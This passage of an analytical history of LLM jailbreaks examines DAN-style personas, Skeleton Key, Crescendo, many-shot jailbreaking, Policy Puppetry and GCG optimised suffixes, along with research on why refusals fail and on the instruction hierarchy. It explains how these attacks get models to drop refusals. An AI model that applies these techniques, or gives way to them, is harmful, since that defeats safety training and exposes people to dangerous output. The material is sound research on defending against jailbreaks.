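To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, mixed with harmless material. Supplying five harmful tokens then succeeded in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. Suffixes optimised to produce an affirmative opening still succeeded in 18.4% of cases, down from 36.5%, so the shallowness of the training probably explains only part of their success. The experiment shows why an affirmative opening is so useful to an attacker,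 but it did not include persona prompts, so it does not show how much of DAN's success came from such an opening.

The depth also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly a staged training method and a standard one suppressed unsafe tokens. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

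A model may represent an answer as harmful even while writing it, and that information could support a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce a chatbot's reply into the middle of answers. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the answers grew longer.

### Personas inside the model

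A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. To find how a model represents a trait, researchers average these numbers over prompts that show the trait and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. They call the result a direction, and adding it to the model's internal state or removing it can change the model's answer.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted activation directions for hundreds of characters. These directions differed mainly in how far they were from the model's default persona, the helpful assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept models close to the default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Limiting this movement reduced harmful answers. The default assistant therefore seems to be one of many characters a model can produce, which helps explain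 why asking it to play another could affect refusals.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested role-play prompts directly on three families of open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how differently the model represented the two, with and without role-play. Let *r* be the difference without role-play and *δ* the difference with it. Their score is

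*ρ* = ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

where the numerator measures how far *δ* points in the same direction as *r*. A score near 1 means that role-play left the difference intact, and a score near 0 means that little of it remained. (The researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.)

When role-play succeeded, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained strong at the tokens of the request but shrank at the tokens just before the answer. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by role-play restored refusals, so those changes influenced the outcome. This fits competing objectives well, because the model still distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one. It doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation, since a model could recognise harm in a role-play without having learned to refuse in that setting.

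Chowdhury and colleagues also divided their prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. This may be why so many forum prompts combined a character with a fictional setting and a list of rules.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona without a role-play prompt. They added a "compliant" direction at layer 20 of two small models. In one of them, Llama 3.1, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the answers were real compliance, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. The compliant direction was almost at right angles to the direction associated with refusal, so adding it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction.

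Removing the compliant direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this mostly undid what Zhong and Li had just added at the same layer. They treat it as their strongest evidence that the persona controls whether a refusal appears, though the result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%.

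The strength of refusal clearly affected how often role-play attacks succeeded in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). Suppressing the persona barely affected the attack, which still succeeded 79.5% of the time. Strengthening refusal reduced the rate to 38.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. The paper concludes that role-play is a persona problem and "not a refusal-strength one", but its results support the weaker claim that strengthening refusal was not enough.

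### Why one prompt works on several models

Chatbots from different developers have different weights, so a prompt written for one might not work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this with 20 open models, 33 jailbreak methods and 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers for every combination and scored them with the StrongREJECT judge.

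The comparison between two models used 10,000 harmless prompts, so it did not depend on how either model refused. For each prompt, each model had a list of the 100 other prompts that it represented most similarly. The similarity between the models was the number of pairs of prompts that appeared in both models' lists, divided by the number that appeared in either model's lists. If the models agreed on half of every list, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

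The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

The researchers next made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer, although the experiment covered only three pairs.

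Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, a deeper problem than gaps in safety training. The final version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. According to the paper, this is because ordinary language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation may be that some models can't read the cipher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has trouble with Base64.

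Not every attack transfers between models that share a representation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) built attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations, and these jailbroke that model but failed on others. DAN prompts, by contrast, were only text, which any chatbot could take as input.

### Shared weakness and independent invention

These findings support the argument that families of jailbreaks could resemble one another without any copying, because chatbots from different developers had much the same weakness. Qi and colleagues found shallow safety training in both Llama 2 and Gemma, and the transfer of persona prompts suggests that other models had the same problem. Claude v1.3 is a partial exception, because role-play had largely stopped working on it by April 2023.

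The argument also assumes that people could find this weakness independently. They didn't need to know how a model works, since they could try a prompt and see at once whether the model refused, as Walker did with the first DAN prompt. The prompts that Wei and colleagues designed are poor evidence of independent discovery, because the researchers already knew about DAN. But in the same study they asked models to invent ways of disguising a request, and Claude suggested Base64. Base64 is common on the web, so Claude had an obvious source for it, but the example shows how easily two attackers could choose the same disguise.

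Finally, prompts that exploit the weakness should look alike, because they all work by making refusal less probable. They would tend to ask for an affirmative opening, forbid apologies or assign a role in which refusing would be out of character. The Alignment Forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* gives some support to a common mechanism. It computed the internal change caused by one group of jailbreaks and used that change to help block jailbreaks from other groups. But the changes also fell into separate clusters for personas, fictional settings and altered styles, so the mechanisms were not identical.

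If all of this is right, an affirmative opening shared by two prompts is weak evidence that they are related. The argument does not explain the name DAN, and it is less convincing for personas because several of Wei and colleagues' methods exploited competing objectives without a character.

The main objection is that a weakness explains why a prompt works, but not where its author got the idea. DAN 5.0 may have exploited competing objectives, but its author still modelled it on DAN 2.0. A shared weakness can also encourage copying, since a prompt that works on several chatbots is more useful to pass on. Transfer between chatbots is therefore compatible with both a shared weakness and copying.

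To show that similar jailbreaks arose independently, we need to know what sources each author used. A jailbreak written before any similar one was public would be a good example, but people rarely document what they have read. An algorithm that builds its text from arbitrary characters would be easier to check, provided its designer did not take the goal of the search from human prompts.

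## Skeleton Key and prompts that rewrite the rules

A rule-rewriting prompt is meant to get a model to accept changed guidelines without taking on a new persona. The best-known example is Skeleton Key, which Microsoft disclosed on 26 June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Its discoverer described in detail how he found it, so it is a good case for testing whether a later jailbreak descends from DAN.

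### How Russinovich found it

In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, described asking Llama 3, then a new model from Meta, for its system message. The model replied that it had none and that its guidelines were to be safe. Russinovich asked whether it could modify those guidelines, and it replied that it could. He then claimed to need uncensored output for research and asked for a warning before anything harmful. Llama 3 agreed and went on to answer requests of a kind it was trained to refuse.

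He took this for a gap in Meta's training, but the same approach worked on models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Some of them resisted until he added that the conversation took place in a safe research setting among people trained in ethics and safety. He presented the technique at Microsoft's Build conference as "Master Key", before the company renamed it. (*MasterKey* (2023), an academic system that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, is a different work.)

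Microsoft describes the technique as asking a model to "augment, rather than change" its guidelines. Suppose the student who wants the ending of *Hamlet* faces a chatbot trained to withhold spoilers. He says he is a drama scholar and proposes an extra rule, under which the chatbot gives spoilers with a warning instead of withholding them. He doesn't ask it to drop its existing rule or become someone else. If the chatbot accepts, he asks directly how the play ends.

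Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, attribute the attack's success to competing objectives, the conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An affirmative opening may also contribute in two ways. The model has already agreed to the new rule when the forbidden question arrives, so a refusal would be an odd continuation. The warning label then starts the answer with a word that leads into the forbidden material rather than into an apology. Microsoft did not publish measurements of either effect.

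### The seven models and the missing success rates

Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 and listed seven affected models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. It labelled the first two "base" and the others "hosted". Llama 3 70B Instruct had gone through safety training, so "base" cannot mean a model without such training here. In the podcast, Russinovich named Gemini Ultra rather than Gemini Pro.

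The requests covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from the warning. But the company gave no success rates. It did not report how many requests it sent to each model, how often it repeated them or who judged the answers.

Those numbers would matter even if no model ever refused. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with any success rate above about 74%, because a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For a hundred out of a hundred, the limit is about 97%. If Russinovich also adjusted the wording until each model complied, the result shows only that each listed model complied with some version of the prompt, not that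 one fixed prompt worked on all of them.

GPT-4, which is not on the list, resisted the prompt in the user's text but not in the system message. Most software built on GPT-4 doesn't let users write the system message, but people who use the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface can.

Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it. It updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and set Prompt Shields, an input filter on Azure, to detect the attack. It advised customers to filter inputs and outputs, to monitor for abuse with a separate AI system, and to write system messages that instruct the model to prevent attempts to undermine its safety instructions. Of these measures, only the system message is meant to change how the model responds to the prompt. Russinovich told the podcast that today's language models are inherently susceptible to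 jailbreaks.

### What other researchers found

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in the research programme MATS, rebuilt Skeleton Key as one of six attacks for a benchmark. They tested it on GPT-4o and on small models from Meta and Mistral, each behind a classifier that screened the input. They dropped any attack that never succeeded on a given model. The only one dropped was many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, so Skeleton Key succeeded at least once on all three models. This independently confirms that the attack could work on GPT-4o, one of the seven models Microsoft tested, but not that it worked every time.

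Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that, with no added defence, Skeleton Key succeeded in 52.0% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, 42.9% on Qwen2.5 7B and 65.3% on Mistral 7B. These percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 64 successes out of 98.

A success rate of about half is far below full compliance, but it doesn't contradict Microsoft. None of these three models was among the seven, and all are far smaller than Llama 3 70B. Russinovich had also reworded his prompts when a model resisted, which the researchers could not do because they used prompts from Peng and colleagues' benchmark. Because they reused those prompts, the two studies are not separate reconstructions of the attack.

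Chen and colleagues also tested a short reminder to answer responsibly, a defence that resembles Microsoft's advice about system messages. It reduced the average attack success rate from 53.4% to 39.5%, but made no difference on Qwen.

Some later tests use the name for a different kind of prompt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated platform that applied a "skeleton key" wrapper to a Llama 4 model. The paper defines the wrapper as a persona that tells the model to ignore safety guidelines. That definition fits DAN better than it fits Microsoft's prompt, so a result obtained with the wrapper is not a clean replication of Microsoft's work.

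### What changed from DAN

A DAN prompt invents a character to whom ChatGPT's rules don't apply, whereas Skeleton Key alters the rules without changing the model's identity. This changes what a defender has to train against, because training that taught Claude v1.3 to reject role-play prompts, even harmless ones, would not necessarily cover a prompt with no character in it.

Skeleton Key also gives a reason for the change. Walker's DAN prompt asked the model to play along, and DAN 5.0 threatened the character with death, but neither claimed a legitimate purpose for the answers. Russinovich's prompt presents the user as a responsible professional, and the warning label makes the new rule look like a safety measure.

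Once a model has accepted Skeleton Key's new rule, the user can make requests directly. Microsoft stresses this as a contrast with Crescendo, a jailbreak in which the user approaches the forbidden request indirectly. It was no advance on DAN, whose users also made direct requests after setting up the character.

### Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking

Russinovich and two Microsoft colleagues, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, published Crescendo on 2 April 2024, according to SC Media. In a Crescendo attack, the user starts with an innocent question and asks for a little more each time, referring back to the model's own answers. The student might ask which Elizabethan tragedies were popular, then ask about the third one the chatbot mentioned, then about its main characters and finally about what happens to them. He never proposes a new rule, and no single message looks much like a request for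 a spoiler.

*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) measured how much the earlier steps matter, using the mild goal of getting a paragraph that contains a swear word. The prompts asked for a short history of English profanity, then a history of the word, and then a paragraph using "it". The full sequence succeeded 99.9% of the time, but only 17.3% of the time without the first step. When the last prompt named the word instead of saying "it", the rate fell below 1%, even with all the earlier steps included. Crescendo thus depends on indirect wording that Skeleton Key makes unnecessary.

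They also added the sentences of an earlier successful answer to the conversation one by one, and measured how the probability of an affirmative opening, "Sure", changed. When they removed the most influential sentence, the probability of success stayed high, so no single sentence was responsible.

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in the same month, fills the conversation with examples instead, and the prompt need not mention guidelines. The student would paste in a long series of invented exchanges in which a chatbot gives away the endings of other plays, and then ask about *Hamlet*. Language models can pick up patterns from their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning, and in this case the model picks up the pattern of complying with such requests.

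Russinovich and Salem compared the two techniques on 50 harmful requests, using a program that has GPT-4 write Crescendo's questions. The models they tested are from 2023 and 2024. In the table, "average" is the mean success rate, and "requests answered" is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, counted as yes or no.

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, requests answered | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, requests answered |
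|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

Crescendo got GPT-4 to comply with 49 of the 50 requests at least once, but its average success rate was little more than half. Its inventors ran the comparison with many-shot jailbreaking themselves, so an independent test would be better evidence that Crescendo is more effective. *AJAR* (2026) did reproduce the attack itself. Two implementations each succeeded on about nine in ten of 200 harmful behaviours, in fewer than four turns on average.

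Microsoft calls Skeleton Key a multi-turn technique too, but unlike Crescendo, it doesn't need to escalate once one exchange has established the rule. The distinction matters for testing. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that closed models rank differently on single-turn and multi-turn tests, so resistance to a one-message jailbreak is a poor guide to resistance to Crescendo.

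| Technique | Publication | What comes before the forbidden request | Form of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | December 2022 | A character without rules | Direct |
| Many-shot | April 2024 | Many invented examples of compliance | Direct |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | Milder questions and the model's answers | Indirect |
| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | An added guideline and a claimed research setting | Direct |

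### Does Skeleton Key descend from DAN?

DAN and Skeleton Key both prepare the model before the forbidden request, change which rules seem to apply, and then work with many payloads. This resemblance alone does not show that Skeleton Key descends from DAN. The case for descent depends on showing that the resemblance is of a kind that copying would explain, that DAN came first, that Russinovich knew of it, and that he drew on it.

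Skeleton Key resembles DAN in features that help the attack, which are weak evidence of descent because people inventing jailbreaks independently would often use them too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a device for suspending the rules would appear in 80% of DAN's descendants and 60% of independently invented jailbreaks. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of descent at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the shared feature were instead a character's name that appeared in 20% of descendants and 0.1% of independent inventions, the probability would be 99.5%. Skeleton Key, as Microsoft describes it, has no such distinctive feature. It doesn't include the name DAN, a token game, paired answers or a leftover phrase from an older prompt.

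Its claim of a respectable purpose is not distinctive either. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), researchers invited people to break a model's restrictions in nine tasks. The technique participants most often used by itself was to present the request in a harmless context, which 36 people did a total of 51 times. It was also the only technique that succeeded at least once on every task. Some participants may have learned it from published jailbreaks, but its popularity suggests that people arrive at it easily.

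DAN appeared in December 2022, about sixteen months before Microsoft began testing Skeleton Key. Skeleton Key could therefore have descended from DAN, but the same is true of every jailbreak from 2024.

Russinovich almost certainly knew of DAN as well. He joined Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, as a volunteer in early 2023, when newspapers were writing about DAN. While preparing GPT-4 for release in Bing's chatbot, the team found new jailbreaks every few days and listed them in spreadsheets. In an earlier post on AI jailbreaks, dated 4 June, Microsoft (2024) gives DAN as an example of attacks that add instructions to a single input, and Crescendo as an example of those that take several turns.

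That post is weaker evidence than it looks. Its author was Richard Diver, not Russinovich, and he wrote it after tests of Skeleton Key had begun. It shows that Microsoft's security staff knew about DAN, but so did nearly everyone who worked on jailbreaks. It also treats DAN as an alternative to Crescendo and does not describe either as the source of anything else.

Microsoft's disclosure of Skeleton Key doesn't mention DAN, and neither did Russinovich in the podcast. The omission would mean more in an academic paper, where readers expect citations of earlier work, than in a company's blog post. But Russinovich also gave a different origin. He said that Llama 3's answer to a question about something else mentioned its guidelines, which gave him the idea of changing them. The finished prompt fits his account, since it is about guidelines rather than characters.

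His account is also limited, because he gave it some weeks after the event and admitted that he didn't know what had prompted him to question the model that evening. After a year of breaking chatbots, he could have absorbed the general idea from DAN or any of its successors without noticing, though that influence would be too diffuse to count as descent. The record suggests that the idea was published earlier and that he had probably been exposed to it, but the specific evidence favours the view that he reached it independently.

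The same podcast describes a better-documented case of convergence, in which Russinovich and Eldan discovered that they had separately found the approach that became Crescendo. Both were testing GPT-4 for the red team, though, so they could have seen the same list of earlier attacks.

### Older prompts about guidelines and exceptions

Amateurs had already written prompts that use much the same idea as Skeleton Key, so Microsoft's description of it as "a newly discovered type of jailbreak attack" is hard to defend. Two of the eleven largest prompt families in *Do Anything Now*, whose collection ended in December 2023, use this idea. Prompts in the "Guidelines" family replace the developer's instructions with others, and prompts in the "Exception" family declare the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules.

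Skeleton Key combines versions of both. The claim about trained researchers is meant to justify treating the conversation as an exception, and the request for a warning supplies the new guideline. Unlike the "Guidelines" family, it presents the change as an addition to the model's rules rather than a replacement for them. Models may be more likely to comply with a request framed this way, but nobody has published a comparison of the two wordings on the same models.

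Developer Mode is another precedent, since its simplest prompts let the model keep its own name. Prompts without an alter ego were therefore not new, though they were unusual in 2023, when most prompt writers combined several devices.

Microsoft did contribute a short prompt, the use of a warning in place of a refusal, and a demonstration on models from six companies. These justify calling Skeleton Key a new technique within an existing family. The only evidence that the older prompts were its ancestors is that they resemble it and came earlier. That is no better than the evidence for DAN, and Russinovich is less likely to have known a particular prompt from a Discord server than the much more famous DAN.

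### Ranking instructions by their source

Rule-rewriting prompts work because a model may act as if the user had the authority to change its rules. One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source, which OpenAI researchers named the "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The developer's policies come first, then the system message, then the user's text, and last any other material the model reads, such as a web page. The model is trained to follow an instruction only as far as it is compatible with everything ranked above it.

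Some training examples contain conflicting instructions. The theatre's system message might limit its chatbot to discussing tickets, while a visitor writes that the management has changed this rule. The training rewards the model for keeping to tickets, because the visitor's claim has only a visitor's authority. Other examples contain compatible instructions, such as a visitor's request for a reply in French, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore its users.

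A model that had fully learned this ranking would not accept Skeleton Key from a user. Even if it believed the user was a researcher, it would treat the new guideline as a request from someone without the authority to set one. Microsoft's result with GPT-4 is consistent with this. The same instruction failed in the user's text but succeeded in the system message, and Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's distinction between the two made it harder for attackers to override the model's behaviour.

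The contrast between the two positions is good evidence for that conclusion, but another factor may have contributed. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing team was sending OpenAI the jailbreaks that the red team found in GPT-4, so the model may also have learned to recognise such attacks in users' messages, where most of them occur. GPT-4 was already resistant before Microsoft disclosed Skeleton Key, so the ranking was a response to this kind of prompt in general, not to Skeleton Key itself.

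Microsoft listed GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, among the affected models without the restriction that applied to GPT-4, and did not explain the difference. The difference shows at least that a developer's later model does not automatically inherit an earlier one's resistance.

The ranking also moves the attack to the system message. An attacker who uses the model through an API often writes that message, and so has the operator's rank as well as the user's. Wei and colleagues had already tested such an attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, using a persona prompt as the system message, and credited the approach to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They noted that it fell outside their main concern, an attacker who only has a chat window. Blocking this attack requires the developer's policies to outrank the system message too.

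Ranking instructions by authority also helps little when they don't conflict. A Skeleton Key prompt contains an explicit request to change the rules, but a Crescendo conversation contains only follow-up questions, and a many-shot prompt contains only examples. The model has to recognise that the questions or examples lead to something it should refuse. And since the model receives every message as part of one sequence of tokens, it has to learn the order of authority in training, and a carefully written prompt may still get around it.

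### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025, the AI security company HiddenLayer published an attack called Policy Puppetry, which combined text written to resemble a policy document with role-play. It therefore belongs to both the rule-rewriting and persona families, which Skeleton Key had made look fairly distinct.

Skeleton Key asks the model to adopt a new guideline, whereas a prompt written as a policy presents the guideline as though someone in authority had already issued it. If a model judges authority by how a text looks as well as by where it appears in the conversation, it can rank such a prompt higher in the instruction hierarchy than it should.

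Policy Puppetry resembles both Skeleton Key and DAN in combining claimed privileges with invented characters. Forum users were already combining these devices in early 2023, and both help to get past a refusal. Their appearance together in 2025 is therefore equally consistent with borrowing and with a fresh search for whatever still worked.

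## Optimised suffixes and their origin in adversarial examples

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023). The paper introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that generates jailbreaks without a human writer. GCG produces optimised suffixes, strings of often unreadable text that an attacker appends to a forbidden request. The suffix makes a safety-trained model more likely to comply. Most of the method is older than ChatGPT and comes from research on image recognition.

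### From altered images to universal triggers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. By 2014, researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. An attacker can find such a change with the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the model's error responds to a slight change in each pixel. The attacker then makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error.

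Jailbreak research took some of its vocabulary from two findings about images. An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others, which researchers called transfer. In 2017, a group showed that a single alteration could also be universal, meaning it worked on many images. Both ideas appear in the title of the GCG paper.

Text is harder to attack in this way. A pixel can be slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different version of the token "play". HotFlip (2017), an attack on text classifiers, got round this by treating the choice of token as if it were continuous. It represents each position in the text as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The gradient for that list gives a rough forecast of what any replacement would do:

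*L*(new) ≈ *L*(old) + *g*(new) − *g*(old)

Here *L* is the loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants, and *g* is the gradient's entry for a token. Suppose the loss is 3.0, and the entries for "play" and "opera" are 0.4 and −0.8. The forecast loss after replacing "play" with "opera" is 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.8. HotFlip made the replacement with the best forecast. But a gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole word is a larger one, so the real loss might be 3.5.

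In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced universal adversarial triggers, which built on HotFlip, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023). A trigger is a single string that an attacker can attach to any input, which is also the form of a universal jailbreak. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated their experiment on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. A ten-token trigger reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 0.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 1.6% on negative ones. Wallace's group also found that triggers made for a small version of the language model GPT-2 worked on a larger one.

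AutoPrompt (2020) addressed HotFlip's unreliable predictions by using the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then ran the model with each candidate and kept the one with the lowest measured loss.

All of these parts existed two years before ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had turned them into a reliable jailbreak because earlier research concentrated on text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, because if a hostile review is rewritten to praise the film, a classifier that labels it positive is correct. The text also has to stay readable, since a classifier's mistakes on gibberish are of little interest. Neither restriction applies to a chatbot, because an answer to a forbidden question is still forbidden when gibberish follows the question.

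### What GCG optimises

GCG looks for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely. Let *x* be the request, *s* the suffix and *t*₁, …, *t*ₕ the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly those tokens:

*L*(*s*) = −log P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₕ | *x*, *s*) = −Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a chatbot trained to withhold spoilers receives the question about *Hamlet* followed by a suffix, and the target is the three tokens "Of", "course" and a comma. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. The first token contributes 0.69, more than two-thirds of the total. A suffix that raised the first probability to 0.9 would increase the joint probability to about 0.65 and reduce the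 loss to 0.43.

After considering other targets, Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees and then repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how *Hamlet* ends". A complete forbidden answer would be too specific a target, because a question has many possible answers and a suffix tailored to one of them would be useless for other questions. "Sure" alone would be too general, since a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that word likely.

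To make a suffix universal, the researchers added up the losses for many requests and searched for one string that reduced the total. The search worked better when they started with a single request and added another each time the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. To help the suffix transfer to other models, they also added up the losses from several models.

### One change to AutoPrompt

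At each step, AutoPrompt first picks one position in the string and then tests different tokens there, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions and keeps the best replacement it finds. Comparing changes across the whole string usually gives a better result than first picking a position at random. Both algorithms ran the same number of tests per step in the comparison, so GCG's advantage did not come from extra computing.

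The researchers compared them on two small models from 2023: Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Meta's Llama 2. In one task, the model had to produce a given harmful string exactly. In another, the algorithm had to find a single suffix using 25 requests, and the researchers then tested that suffix on 100 new ones.

| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
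| Exact string | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama 2 7B | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix, new requests | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, new requests | Llama 2 7B | 35% | 84% |

The 88% and 25% figures measure control over the model's exact words, which a jailbreak doesn't need. AutoPrompt was as good as GCG at getting Vicuna to comply with forbidden requests, but the change from AutoPrompt to GCG made a large difference on Llama 2, which was harder to jailbreak. PEZ and GBDA, which adjust a continuous version of the text and then convert it back into tokens, never produced the exact target strings and rarely succeeded on the requests.

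### Transfer to closed models in 2023

The paper attracted attention because its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers did not have. The researchers made three suffixes, two using Vicuna models and one using Vicuna and Guanaco models, and tested them with 388 requests. The table gives their results for four closed models.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 |
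|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

Some of these figures differ from those elsewhere in the paper. The introduction reports success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while a later summary gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 are the same throughout. The discrepancy is small for GPT-3.5 but important for GPT-4, because a reader of the introduction could easily take 84% as the rate for both models, when the table shows that GPT-4 complied with fewer than half of the requests.

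The highest rates also come from repeated attempts. The last row counts a request as answered if any of the three suffixes worked, or if all three joined together did. No single short suffix worked on as many as half of the requests to any of these models. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If all requests were equally easy and the answers independent, a success rate of 5% to 6% per answer would produce the 36.1% in the table.

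Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Too much optimisation could also reduce transfer. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined while the loss on the original models kept falling slightly, perhaps because the suffix had become specialised to them.

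Human skill still helped. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

### Two parents

GCG's search procedure descends from adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues call it "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method" and name the one thing they changed. They also describe AutoPrompt as an improvement on HotFlip. Later papers differ slightly about GCG's nearest ancestor, but both candidates descend from HotFlip. Jain and colleagues name AutoPrompt, while Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, name Wallace's triggers.

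The affirmative target has a different source. Zou and colleagues write that people who write jailbreaks by hand had already given it some attention, and they credit two papers from 2023. One, by Wei and colleagues, tested prompts that asked for a compliant opening. The other, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, attacked models that accept images as well as text, and often needed to specify only the first token of the answer. Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both that paper and the GCG paper, so they could bring the idea to GCG directly.

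GCG's search method therefore comes from research on adversarial examples, and its goal comes from earlier jailbreaks, partly by way of those two papers. The acknowledgement of earlier jailbreaks is less precise, because it refers to a community and a general idea rather than a particular prompt.

DAN is at most a distant relative of GCG. The possible link is the paper by Wei and colleagues, which studied persona prompts, including DAN, but GCG took only the affirmative opening from it, and that needs no persona. GCG uses no character, invented rules or wording from DAN, and its search starts from arbitrary filler. If nobody had written DAN, AutoPrompt would still have supplied the same search, and people could still have thought of asking for "Sure". A timeline that places GCG seven months after DAN is therefore misleading, because it makes GCG look like the next step in one series.

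GCG is only partly a case of independent invention, though clear cases are also rare among human jailbreaks. The algorithm did not draw on any forums, yet one of its suffixes contained a fairly readable instruction to begin with "Sure", much like one a person might write. However, the researchers had chosen "Sure" as the target before the search began, so the algorithm independently found words that produce this opening but not the idea of using it.

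Later experiments suggest that the gradient, which GCG took from HotFlip, may matter less than this history implies. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a version that proposed replacements at random. The random version succeeded in about 33% of cases and ordinary GCG in about 25%. The comparison tested prompt injection on one small model, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks, but it shows that trying many replacements and keeping the best can work without the gradient.

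### Catching gibberish with a perplexity filter

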